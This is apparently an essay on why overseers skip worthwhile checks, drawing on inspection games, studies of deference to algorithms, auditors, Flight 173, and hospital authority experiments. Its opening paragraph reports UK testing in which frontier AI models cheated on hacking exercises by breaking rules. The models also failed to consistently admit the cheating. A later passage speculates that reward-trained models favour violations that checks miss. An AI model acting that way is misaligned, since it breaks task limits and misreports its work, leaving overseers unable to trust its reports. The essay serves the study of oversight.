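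An update doesn't always change a model's behavior much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran each of several models 475 times on hacking exercises with set limits, and counted it as cheating when a model broke the rules or went outside the task to reach the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and chance could explain the differences. Greater ability doesn't make a model safer to leave unchecked either. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the researchers found no relation between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated, and suspected that training methods were the cause. Overseers also can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, because AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and called them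 wrong less than half the time.

Universities and employers often respond to such findings by telling people to verify everything. Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that this advice defeats itself as models improve. It is meant to make students sceptical, but it works only if they catch errors, and a good model's errors are rare, fluent and hard to catch. Students who make the effort to check and find nothing conclude that the model is reliable, even if they have overlooked an error. Rowe compares this to extinction, in which a habit fades when it no longer brings a reward, and would prefer to teach students which claims they can and can't check independently.

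Rowe offers an argument but no data, and some of the added trust would be justified because the model has improved. The problem is that when students check the model's work and miss an error, they count the result as a success. This part of Rowe's argument is consistent with the arithmetic of weak checks. It also suggests that an overseer needs another source of information about missed errors, or the estimate of p will drift too low.

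### When the person checked can respond

All these calculations assume that p is the same whether or not anyone checks. But a person who knows that nobody checks may start to cut corners. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and they studied it in the 1960s as a model of arms-control inspections.

Suppose a contractor can save effort worth g by skipping the required tests on a piece of code. If the contractor skips them and the overseer checks, the check always reveals the violation and prevents any loss, and the contractor pays a penalty F. If the overseer doesn't check, the overseer loses L. Each check takes time t and has a social cost s, as before. Neither always checking nor never checking is stable. If the overseer always checked, the contractor would always run the tests, so the overseer would do better to skip the checks. But if the overseer never checked, the contractor would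 never run the tests, and checking would become worthwhile again.

The stable outcome is a mixture in which neither can gain by changing. Let v be the share of work with a violation and q the share that the overseer checks. The overseer does equally well by checking or not checking when

v × L = t + s, so v = (t + s) / L

and the contractor does equally well by violating or complying when

(1 − q) × g = q × F, so q = g / (g + F)

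With L at $2,000 and t at $0.50, the violation rate settles at 0.025%, or one piece of work in 4,000. Adding a social cost of $2 makes each check five times as expensive, which raises the violation rate fivefold to 0.125%, or one in 800.

The social cost doesn't make the overseer check less often, because the rate of checking depends only on what the contractor stands to gain and lose. If skipping the tests saves $10 and the penalty is $190, the overseer checks 5% of the work. Doubling the penalty roughly halves the checking but doesn't change the violation rate. If checks catch only 80% of violations, the violation rates become one in 3,200 and one in 640, which are the break-even rates from the basic inequality. The contractor in effect cuts corners up to the point where checking is barely worthwhile for the overseer.

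This conclusion rests on two equations and strict assumptions. Both people know the payoffs, care about nothing else, and choose without seeing what the other has chosen. The overseer bears the whole loss, which has to be larger than the cost of a check. The overseer also can't commit in advance to a rate of checking. An employer who could credibly promise to check a random 6% of the work would deter this contractor, because at any rate above 5% the contractor would, on average, lose more from a violation than they gained.

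The game doesn't fit honest mistakes. A tired colleague who mistypes a dose isn't responding to the odds of a check, so p stays the same however often anyone checks, and the basic inequality is enough. The game also doesn't fit people who would run the tests whether or not anybody looked. Whether it fits AI agents is less clear. The AISI results show that models take forbidden shortcuts, but not that they take more of them when checks are rare, which the game requires. It would apply better to a model trained with rewards for passing checks, because that training could favour violations the checks tend to miss.

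### Overseers who overrule the machine

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some evidence that people don't simply defer to machines. If they did, the costs and benefits of checking would hardly matter. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The fault fed some wrong inputs, often zeros, into the tool, so the workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

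When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Among the cases that should have received the tool's highest warning, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a case with this warning. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried it and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

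The workers did take some account of the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the highest warning, up from 58%. They also seem to have been sensible when they departed from the score. In the 11 to 15 range, investigators opened a case or offered services for more than half of the families they visited whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

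It's less clear that the workers noticed the errors in the scores. They heard the call, could open the same records that the tool drew on, and had learned to do the job without a score. They may have judged each family much as they always had, and so reached the right answer without suspecting the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that this access and experience probably helped, and wonder whether workers who start after the tool's arrival will do as well. Most of the scores were also right or nearly right, and no one assigned the errors at random. But the result is what the economic view would predict, because the stakes were high and checking took little extra effort. Much of the evidence against a wrong score came in the phone call that the worker had to take anyway.

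People sometimes trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the algorithm is more accurate than a person. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasts of business students' performance despite clear evidence that the algorithm's were better. So people don't always defer to algorithms, but rejecting them for this reason makes little economic sense, because it lets a few visible errors outweigh the whole record. Rejecting advice out of general distrust also involves no more checking than accepting it out of habit.

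Whether people show automation bias or algorithm aversion may depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis and monitoring, where a person could in principle find the right answer, while most evidence of algorithm aversion comes from forecasting, where everyone is sometimes wrong. Approving an agent's command is closer to diagnosis, because a developer can usually find out what the command will do. Developers may therefore be less ready to overrule an agent than the hotline workers were to overrule a forecast.

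## The social view: a check can be taken as an accusation

According to the social view, people skip checks they consider worthwhile because a check implies something about the person whose work is being checked. When a nurse asks a colleague to show how he worked out a dose, he may take it to mean that she thinks he is careless, even if she asks everyone. She may have a spare minute, know that doses go wrong, and be able to redo the sum, yet still keep quiet because of how the question would sound. A hotline worker who departs from a risk score doesn't have this problem, because nobody takes it personally.

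The social view is compatible with the economic view, since the inequality already includes the social cost s, but it changes which remedies look promising. Software that cuts a check from two minutes to ten seconds doesn't help a nurse who dreads asking, and neither does a lecture on how often doses go wrong.

The sociologist Erving Goffman, writing in the 1950s, used the word "face" for the favourable picture of themselves that people present in company and count on others to accept. People usually protect one another's face as well as their own. They pretend not to notice a slip, for instance, because one person's loss of face embarrasses everyone in the room. In the 1980s the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on this idea. They separated the wish for approval from the wish to be left alone. A request to see someone's working threatens both, because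 it hints at a mistake and takes up the person's time. In their theory, the weight of such a threat is

W = D + P + R

where D is the social distance between the two people, P the power that the person addressed has over the speaker, and R how much of an imposition their culture considers the request. As W rises, people go from asking bluntly to softening the request ("I'm probably being slow, but could you take me through this?"), then to hinting, and finally to saying nothing. For a checker, saying nothing means skipping the check, and a hint may be so delicate that the colleague misses it.

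The three terms have no common unit, so the formula can rank requests but can't predict when a nurse will speak up. The term for distance is also doubtful, because it implies that checking a friend is easier than checking a stranger, but a friend may take it harder. Dental patients who had known their dentist longer have chosen more expensive treatment. That may be because refusing gets more awkward over the years, or because they had come to trust the dentist more.

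### Turning down advice

An overseer who has found a fault still has to tell someone about it. In most experiments on this step, people receive advice they don't trust and must either follow it or let the adviser see that they won't.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) showed that bad advice can become harder to refuse once the adviser admits a conflict of interest. The experimenters paired strangers in Pittsburgh as adviser and chooser. The chooser had to roll one of two dice, A or B, and could see the prizes for each. Die A was clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. But most of the advisers would win something only if the chooser took B. When these advisers kept their interest secret, 42% of choosers took B. When they admitted it in writing, 76% did, although the admission tended to lower the choosers' trust in the advice. Another experiment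 raised the top prize to $50, and the gap was wider, with 30% taking B without an admission and 75% with one.

Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the American word for a beggar. "I gain if you take B" sounds like "please take B", and people find it hard to refuse a request to someone's face. In a further experiment, all the choosers knew about the adviser's interest, but they learned of it in different ways. When the adviser admitted it, 77% took B. When the experimenters told the chooser instead, 60% took B if the adviser knew this and 43% if the adviser didn't. Trust in the advice was about the same in all three groups, so the choosers seem to have been responding to what the adviser would infer from a refusal. Privacy also made it easier to refuse. In front of an adviser who had admitted an interest, 71% took B, but only 41% still wanted it after the adviser had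 left and they could change their minds.

These choosers mainly wanted to avoid seeming unhelpful. People with insinuation anxiety worry instead that rejecting advice will imply they think the adviser is biased or dishonest. A customer might feel sorry for a car dealer who needs one more sale to keep his job, but wouldn't worry about insulting him, because everyone expects dealers to look after themselves. Refusing to buy a car from a close friend is more likely to feel like an accusation.

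The same three researchers published four experiments on insinuation anxiety in 2018. In the first, 112 people played a patient and heard a recording of a doctor recommending a clinical trial over a standard drug. Half of them also heard him admit that he would receive a referral fee. The admission lowered trust from 4.02 to 3.68 on a five-point scale. It also made people worry more that the doctor would take a refusal to mean they thought he was biased. This measure of insinuation anxiety rose from 2.41 to 3.13. Willingness to follow the advice was 3.48 without the admission and 3.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

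Two opposite effects can produce a result like this. If each point of lost trust lowered willingness by one point, and each point of added anxiety raised it by a quarter of a point, then the 0.34 fall in trust and the 0.72 rise in anxiety would change willingness by −0.34 + 0.18, or −0.16, which is close to the actual −0.18. These weights are invented and others would fit as well, but they show that people's behavior can stay steady while their reasons for it change. Some of these patients may have trusted the advice less but agreed to it because refusing had become more awkward.

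The second experiment, with 785 people, varied how patients learned of the doctor's financial interest. Insinuation anxiety averaged 2.28 when nobody mentioned the interest and 2.73 when the doctor disclosed it. It was 2.78 when patients also knew that the law required him to tell them, so knowing about the legal duty did not reduce their anxiety. In another group, a receptionist handed over a sheet from the clinic's director that disclosed the interest. Anxiety rose only to 2.54 in this group, though the difference from the doctor's own disclosure could be due to chance. Trust fell about as far as when the doctor told patients himself, and they were less willing to follow his advice (2.89, compared with 3.14). The choices in the dice experiment are better evidence that disclosure by a third party makes refusal easier.

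In the third experiment, some of the 485 university alumni heard a doctor say that their joining his trial would help his career. This raised insinuation anxiety from 1.98 to about 2.35, whether he described the help as modest or tremendous. A doctor who said he had nothing to gain lowered it to 1.71. Alumni who heard the admission felt no more pressure to help the doctor than those who heard none, which is the clearest evidence that insinuation anxiety and pressure to help are separate.

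Average anxiety exceeded the scales' midpoint of 3 in only one group across the three experiments, so the typical patient didn't report being worried. People may underestimate how awkward it would be to refuse a real doctor, so the fourth experiment took place face to face. A man in business clothes, who was working for the researchers, offered 253 passengers on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island $5 to complete a short survey. They could then swap the $5 for a lottery that paid between nothing and $10 and was worth $4.72 on average. When he gave no advice, 8% took the lottery, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he recommended it and admitted that he would get a small bonus if they took it, 42% did. When he recommended it and made a remark about risk instead of the admission, only 17% did, so the extra conversation doesn't explain the increase.

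The admission clearly changed what passengers did, but the evidence about why is weaker. Insinuation anxiety was only slightly higher after the admission (2.89 compared with 2.59), a gap that could be due to chance, and some passengers may have wanted to do the man a favour. The researchers had not predicted a difference between the sexes, but 47% of women and 29% of men took the lottery after the admission, and only the women reported more anxiety. Everyone dealt with the same middle-aged man, so another adviser might have had a different effect. Giving in also cost just 28 cents on average. A nurse who lets a wrong dose through to avoid a scene risks far more, and people may be more willing to speak up when more is at stake.

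### Calling a stranger a liar

If people hate to accuse, they should resist a machine that tells them someone is lying, even when it is usually right. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people ten statements each about events such as operations and car accidents. A fictitious AI rated every statement from −50 (confident that it was a lie) to +50 (confident that it was true), and participants then gave their own rating on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. On average, participants' ratings were 19 points closer to the truthful end than the AI's "lie" ratings and 5 points further from it than the AI's "true" ratings. These gaps grew with the AI's confidence.

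*Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) attributes this in its headline to people not wanting to accuse others of lying. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants also pulled back from confident ratings of "true". Simple averaging would produce much of the same pattern. For example, someone with a mild hunch that a statement is true, worth +10, might always settle halfway between the hunch and the AI's rating. They would change a rating of −5 to +2.5, a move of 7.5 points. They would change −45 to −17.5, a move of 27.5 points, and +45 to +27.5, a move of 17.5 points. This person moves furthest from confident ratings, and further from accusations than from acquittals, without being reluctant to make either judgment. They also accept the confident accusation and reject the hesitant one.

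Averaging would also explain why participants' final ratings were less accurate than the better AI's. Given one true statement and one lie, the AI rated the true one higher about 90% of the time, while participants did so in their final ratings about 76% of the time. People are little better than chance at spotting lies, so mixing their judgments into the AI's ratings mostly adds noise. Participants who thought they were better at the task than the AI gave ratings that were further from the AI's.

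Participants also had little to fear from accusing someone. The researchers offered no reward for accuracy and mentioned no consequences for the writers, who were unlikely to hear the verdict. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the social cost of a false accusation contributed, but a habit of believing people, as in Levine's truth-default theory, would explain the mild hunch just as well.

In a better test, both the judge and the person being judged have money at stake. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues gave each of 2,040 judges one stranger's statement about weekend plans. Judges earned 50p for correctly calling it true or false. They knew that half the statements in the collection were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Judges who worked without an algorithm called only 19%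 of the statements false.

Even a faint reluctance to accuse the writer is enough to produce a result this strong, because acting on it cost the judges almost nothing. They were right 46% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and a judge who can't tell truth from lies expects to earn 25p whichever answer he gives.

Another group saw the verdict of an algorithm that was right about two-thirds of the time. When it classed a statement as true, 87% of judges agreed, but when it classed one as false, only 40% did. Its "false" verdicts were correct 63% of the time, so a judge who rejected one gave up about 13p on average, though the judges didn't know its record. The gap in agreement could be another sign of a refusal to accuse, or it could mean only that most judges ignored the algorithm and usually answered "true". A third group could choose whether to pay 5p for the verdict. About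 31% did, and 85% of the buyers who received a "false" verdict followed it. If 31% of the judges who received the verdict unasked used it in the same way, and the rest ignored it and accused a fifth of the time, as unaided judges did, then 40% of the "false" verdicts would be followed, which matches the result.

The judges who bought the algorithm's verdict were quite willing to accuse. They may have felt that the algorithm shared the blame, or they may have thought it was more accurate than they were. Von Schenk and colleagues found some support for the accuracy explanation, since people who rated the algorithm's judgement above their own were more likely to ask for its verdict. Whether people expected to feel guilty about a false accusation was not linked to how likely they were to ask.

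In these experiments, agreeing with the machine meant accusing a person, so any reluctance to offend worked against the machine. The nurse faces the opposite pressure, because it is more polite to accept her colleague's figure. An overseer's wish to avoid offence can therefore lead to too many approvals in one job and too many refusals in another, depending on who would be hurt. But people don't always take the kinder course. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which experts accepted wrongly harsh decisions more often when they believed an AI rather than a person had made them, even though correcting the AI would have hurt nobody's feelings.

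### Auditors are paid to doubt

Auditors examine a company's accounts for investors and others who rely on them. Their professional standards require scepticism, which means looking for persuasive evidence instead of taking managers' word. But the company under audit pays the fee and can hire another firm next year. Auditors sometimes collect less evidence to avoid an unpleasant conversation with the company's managers. *The Effect of Staff Auditor Reputation and Reputation Management* (2018) notes that questioning clients and showing scepticism improve an audit but can have personal drawbacks for the auditor.

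Their fear has some basis. The American Accounting Association's *You Catch More Flies with Honey* summarises an experiment in which 219 working people who had dealt with auditors each played a manager in a dispute over whether ageing stock had lost value. When the auditor was more sceptical than they had expected, their negative feelings towards the auditor rose by about five points on the researchers' measure, and these feelings made them less cooperative. The added scepticism did not, by itself, produce more evidence.

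The researchers also tried three ways of softening the approach. A brief compliment lowered negative feelings by about five points. An apology made no significant difference, and neither did an explanation that the standards required the questions. When the sceptical auditor paid a compliment, 51% of participants shared evidence that contradicted their position, compared with 23% when the auditor did nothing to soften the approach. If an auditor recognises the problem in 80% of the cases where the client shares such evidence, he will find it 41% of the time with the compliment and 18% without it. When a checker depends on the other person's help, giving offence raises s and also lowers d, the chance of finding the error.

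Eutsler, Holderness and colleagues (2019), in *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will*, reported similar results from 137 people. High scepticism created ill will, which made people hand over less evidence and recommend more strongly that the company change auditors. A second experiment, with 183 people, compared clients who knew the evidence didn't support their accounts with clients who had stronger evidence. The clients with weak support resented a sceptical auditor less, presumably because they expected hard questions.

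People whose work is sound are therefore the most likely to take offence. When errors are rare, almost every check falls on someone who did nothing wrong (999 of every 1,000 checks, if one piece of work in 1,000 contains an error). A checker also shouldn't read indignation as a sign of guilt. However, all these clients were role-playing. A real manager would have a bonus or a job to protect and years of dealings with the same auditor, either of which could make the reaction stronger or weaker.

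The way an auditor asks a question seems to matter too. Hawkins (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Medium on Professional Skepticism in Auditor-Client Interactions*, compared four ways of questioning a client and found that auditors were more sceptical by email than by online chat, by video or in person. Not seeing the client's face doesn't explain this on its own, because chat hides the face too. With email, unlike the other three, nobody is waiting for an immediate reply, so the auditor has time to work out what is wrong with an answer and to find a polite way of asking about it. The comparison can't show which of these matters more.

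### What distrust does to effort

Someone who feels distrusted may also stop trying. *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004; final version 2006) tested this with a simple game. One player, the agent, decided how much to do for another, the principal. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum. The two had conflicting interests, so a principal who expected the agent to be selfish should have imposed one. Most principals instead trusted the agent to perform well voluntarily. This was often wise, because agents were less motivated when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly described it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

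Whether control is worthwhile depends on the mix of people it affects. Suppose that half of a firm's workers would do 30 units of work unprompted and the other half none, for an average of 15. A minimum of 10 units forces the idle half to do 10. If the willing half take offence and drop to 15, the average falls to 12.5 and the firm is worse off. If they take offence but drop only to 25, the average rises to 17.5 and the firm gains.

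Later results suggest that the smaller drop is more common. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) reports three repetitions of the game with the low and medium minimums, involving 364 students in all, whose results largely conflicted with Falk and Kosfeld's. Agents still did somewhat less voluntarily when principals controlled them, but the effect was mostly small, and principals showed little trust. Some people therefore do react as checkers fear, but the original experiment probably exaggerates the usual size of the reaction.

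A minimum also isn't strictly a check, because it takes away options and reveals no errors. A programmer whose colleague rereads her code can still write it as she likes, so she may mind less than the agents did. But the colleague is looking for mistakes, and the programmer may take that as a judgement on her skill, which a minimum amount of work doesn't imply. If this makes her less careful, the check raises p, the chance of an error, in the next code she writes.

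## Rank and expertise: why juniors leave seniors unchecked

Most people in those experiments were dealing with strangers or equals. At work, the person whose output needs checking is often the checker's superior. This creates an authority gradient, a difference in rank or expertise between the person with a doubt and the person who ought to hear it, which raises the social cost of a check. A senior usually has some say over a junior's next job, so giving offence can harm the junior's career. A mistaken challenge is also more humiliating when the senior knew better.

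Rank also affects whose judgment the junior trusts. A consultant with twenty years' experience is probably right more often than a trainee, so a trainee who sees a surprising dose has good reason to suspect their own arithmetic first. This deference to expertise would remain even if the consultant had no power over anyone's career.

Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022), in *Facing hierarchy*, heard both reasons, rank and expertise, from eight trainee obstetricians in Ottawa. Each had just completed a simulation in which the baby's heart trace showed the need for an urgent caesarean and the supervisor, following a secret script, refused to act. One trainee feared that a challenge would "affect my ability to get a job". Another thought, "maybe it's because I'm actually wrong. I am learning, right?"

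Fear and deference need different remedies. A trainee who is sure a dose is wrong but fears a bad reference needs protection, and more pharmacology lessons won't help. Promising that nobody will retaliate does very little for a trainee who assumes the consultant has a good reason. That trainee needs a source of information, such as a dose limit printed on the label or a colleague to ask.

Deference to expertise also justifies less silence than it seems to. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the senior is right a share S of the time and the junior a share J, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the junior is right is

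(1 − S) × J / ((1 − S) × J + S × (1 − J))

If the senior is right 99% of the time and the junior 90%, the chance that the senior is wrong when they disagree is 8.3%. The junior is usually the one who is wrong and should normally let the senior decide. But the chance of a senior error is still about eight times the 1% it was before they disagreed. If an error would cost $2,000 and a 30-second question would reveal four errors in five, asking is worth about $133, so the junior has good reason to ask before deferring.

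### Flight 173

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for an hour in good weather until it ran out of fuel and crashed. Ten of the 189 people on board died. The crew had talked about the fuel repeatedly. The cockpit recorder captured their conversation, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set it out in its accident report, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979).

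The captain had more than 27,000 flight hours and had held his rank since 1959. The first officer had about 5,200 hours and had flown the DC-8 in that role for six months. A flight engineer managed the aircraft's systems. At about 5:12 pm the landing gear dropped with a thump, and the cockpit lights did not confirm that all of it had locked. The captain decided to circle while the crew investigated and the cabin staff prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The aircraft had about 13,300 pounds of fuel and was burning 220 pounds a minute, so it could stay up for about an hour.

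At 5:46 the first officer asked the flight engineer how much fuel they had, and the engineer said 5,000 pounds. Two minutes later the first officer asked the captain, who gave the same figure. The captain then told the engineer to work out their landing weight, assuming another fifteen minutes in the air and 3,000 or 4,000 pounds of fuel left at the end. The first officer asked, "Fifteen minutes?" The engineer said this was not enough and that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here."

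He was right, because fifteen minutes of flying would burn 3,300 pounds of fuel and leave them with well under 2,000. His warning was the plainest the captain received before an engine failed, but about a minute later the captain had the engineer tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds.

At 5:56 the first officer asked about the fuel again, and the engineer said 4,000 pounds. The captain sent the engineer to the cabin for four minutes to check on the preparations. At 6:01, about five nautical miles from the airport, the first officer accepted a controller's instruction to turn away from it, and the captain did not object. The engineer came back and said, "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." The captain replied with instructions about the fuel pumps in case the gear collapsed on landing. He had probably taken in the number, because a minute later he gave it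 to the controllers himself.

Nobody mentioned that three thousand pounds of fuel would last less than fourteen minutes. At 6:06 the first officer said they were going to lose an engine. The captain asked why twice, and the first officer answered, "Fuel." They were soon 19 nautical miles from the airport, and the last engines failed at about 6:13.

The captain had heard a series of accurate figures, mostly without hearing what they would lead to, and that silence may have reassured him. The NTSB pointed out that a captain can take a first officer's silence as a sign that his judgement is sound, so a junior who skips a check may leave the senior more confident than if the junior had not been there.

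The investigators found that the two men either did not fully grasp how critical the fuel was or did not get their concern across. They thought that a crew who had grasped it would have talked about the time remaining. They wrote that a captain's stature may put pressure on a crew, but they did not establish that it had kept these two from speaking up. AVweb's *Close-Up*, which reprints the investigation, goes further in a passage on crew training, stating that the first officer knew the aircraft was low on fuel and failed to express his concern convincingly.

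Speaking up would not have saved the flight if nobody had calculated how many minutes the remaining pounds of fuel would last, and the captain had apparently not assigned anyone that job. The investigators' recommendation addressed both possible failures to some extent, since they wanted airlines to train captains to involve their crews and other crew members to assert themselves.

### An overdose ordered by telephone

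The best-known hospital experiment on authority is also less clearly about fear than its reputation suggests. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how Charles Hofling and his colleagues had an unknown "Dr Smith" telephone 22 nurses on night duty and tell each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. The label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose, the drug was not on the ward's list, and hospital rules forbade telephone orders for medication. Twenty-one nurses set out to give the drug, actually a sugar pill, before a hidden observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse.

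About half of the 21 nurses had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Neither reason involves fear, although the nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and were annoyed when a nurse refused. The drug was fictitious, so the nurses had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the doctor's.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real doctor they also knew, and they were free to consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give the drug. JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, attributes the refusals to the chance to talk to others, but the researchers changed all three conditions at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The result still fits deference better than fear as an explanation for why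 nurses obey. A doctor the nurses knew could hold a grudge, which should have made refusing harder, while their knowledge of Valium gave them grounds to refuse.

More recent results fall between these extremes. Simply Psychology reports that Delaloye and colleagues (2020) ran an emergency simulation with 48 teams, in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect order for a heart-rhythm drug to treat a child. Half the teams followed it. They were more likely to do so when the actor behaved more hierarchically, though this is only an association.

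### Hints in the delivery room

Juniors who do speak up often only hint at the problem. Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024), in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, staged the same obstetric emergency 13 times with staff from a hospital in Ontario. In each run, a senior obstetrician secretly followed a script with five errors or lapses, such as asking for a drug the patient should not have or leaving in the middle of the crisis. The other 26 participants were trainees, nurses, midwives and family doctors. They very rarely objected openly, and instead either accepted the error or hinted at it. In interviews, they said that at work they hint by asking a question "for my own learning", saying they feel unsure, mentioning a heart rate, or preparing equipment for an operation the senior has not yet ordered.

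The main argument for hinting is that a woman in labour is awake, and participants thought that contradicting the senior in front of her would frighten her and damage her trust in the team. The obstetricians said they preferred hints too, and one thought that good charge nurses teach hinting. A family doctor said that when a nurse remarks that the heart rate has been low for three minutes, it gives "a little nudge" to stop waiting and act. A hint also lets the senior correct the mistake without admitting it.

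Hints can prevent more harm than open challenges, even if they get through less often, because more juniors are willing to give them. In a hypothetical hospital, if 90% of juniors are willing to hint and the senior understands half of the hints, 45% of the errors juniors notice come to light. If 40% are willing to challenge openly and 90% of challenges succeed, 36% come to light. The hospital would have to persuade more than half of its juniors to challenge openly before challenges exposed more errors than hints.

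The simulations suggest that half may be optimistic. The obstetricians knew when they had made a mistake and expected somebody to object, yet they recognised the hints as challenges only in the discussion afterwards, and were surprised that nobody had challenged them directly. A doctor who makes a real mistake usually doesn't know it, so has even less reason to listen for a hint. Some participants warned that hints fail when the senior is tired or distracted, as Flight 173's captain was. Taylor and colleagues did not measure how often a hint would change a decision, and their actors had to make the errors whatever anyone said.

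Hinting can also make a junior feel they have done enough. Some of the trainees Garber and colleagues interviewed only reported the facts, then considered the decision the supervisor's responsibility. Others framed the facts to lead the supervisor to order the caesarean, and a few argued for it outright. One trainee avoided phrases such as "this baby might die", and later reasoned that acting half an hour earlier would probably have made no difference.

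Fear and deference are hard to separate in later accounts, because a person who was afraid to speak may afterwards decide that there was little to say and describe the silence as trust in the senior's judgement. Hofling's nurses also explained themselves after the event, so some of their professed confidence in the doctor may have been an excuse.

### Students who saw the danger

*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) provides clearer evidence that people can see a problem and not say so. The researchers had 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students assist an actor playing a senior doctor, who kept trying to put a breathing tube into a mannequin while its oxygen level fell. Thirty-eight students (64%) challenged him directly, for example by telling him to stop, and 21 did not. According to the researchers, all 59 realised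 the patient was in danger.

All the students had practised speaking up in class about three weeks earlier. The researchers had also asked some of them to write about how obedience leads to medical errors and what they would do to prevent one. The writing exercise made no difference to how many challenged the doctor.

The 21 students who did not challenge the doctor read the oxygen level aloud five times on average, compared with three times for those who did. Their simulations also lasted longer (123 seconds compared with 77), so both groups read it out at about the same rate. Both groups hinted, but the students who challenged the doctor eventually told him directly what had to change.

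The actor was told to say that what happened was "ultimately my responsibility". All 21 heard this, and some backed away from the bed. But 28 students challenged him after hearing it, and one answered that everyone in the room was responsible for the patient. This fits a 1995 study cited by JoVE, in which nurses who refused an order felt more personally responsible than those who complied.

An upset relative had a much larger effect than the writing task. The researchers put an actor playing the patient's sister in about half the simulations, expecting her to distract the students and make them more obedient. With her present, 25 of 29 students challenged the doctor, compared with 13 of 30 without her. Nearly all of the difference came from the respiratory therapy students. Her distress may have made the danger feel more urgent, or given the students someone besides the doctor to answer to.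 The obstetric staff saw an audience as a reason to hint, but here open challenges were more common with one present. The settings differ, since the sister was already alarmed, while the delivery room staff were trying to keep a patient calm.

### Who speaks up, and to whom

Surveys also show that silence depends on the situation. *Conflict in intensive care units* (Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on American trainees. Among those who thought that the patient could come to serious harm, 71% said they would raise a safety threat with a senior physician, but only 20% would raise unprofessional behavior. Among all the trainees surveyed, according to the AMA's *To err is human. To speak up?*, about 60% would raise the safety threat with a senior physician, compared with about 90% if a nurse or another trainee were responsible. Because the threat was the same, the 30-point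 gap is a fairly direct measure of how rank affects trainees' willingness to speak up.

Deference to expertise doesn't adequately explain why trainees are reluctant to mention unprofessional behavior. A trainee may assume that a senior physician has a medical reason for an odd dose, but is less likely to assume one for bad conduct. Objecting to conduct criticizes the person, however politely the trainee words it, and the trainee can feel the kind of insinuation anxiety that patients felt about refusing a doctor's advice.

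All these answers are predictions, and Hofling's questionnaire suggests that people overestimate how firmly they would act. Surveys of past behavior are somewhat more informative. In *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, a 2024 survey of healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, 69% of the 771 with clinical experience said they had stopped a colleague from making an error in the previous month. More than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. In *Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace* (2025), 58% of trainees disagreed that raising safety concerns was difficult.

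The senior's own conduct seems to account for much of this variation. Jabaley and colleagues report that on intensive care rounds, the senior physician's inclusiveness was the main predictor of psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without suffering for it. The speaker's profession made no significant difference. This suggests that training juniors to be brave addresses only part of the problem. It doesn't prove that a more inclusive physician would change a team, since confident teams may also make their leaders more inclusive.

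Seniors may not notice that a problem exists. According to the same review, physicians consistently rate collaboration more highly than nurses do, and a lack of reported conflict can mean that people are suppressing it. A consultant who never hears objections therefore learns little about how often staff have them.

### When the boss may be an impostor

Outside hospitals, the most familiar unchecked order is probably a message that appears to come from the boss and asks for an urgent payment. An accounts clerk can check it by calling the boss on a number the company already has. Replying to the message wouldn't expose a fraud, because the fraudster would confirm the request.

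Suppose one such request in 1,000 is fake, a call exposes 95% of the fakes, and each payment is $100,000. A call saves the company an average of $95 and takes about $2 of the clerk's time. But the request is nearly always genuine, and then the clerk has interrupted a busy superior to ask whether they really sent it. The clerk bears all the awkwardness of a call that mostly protects the company.

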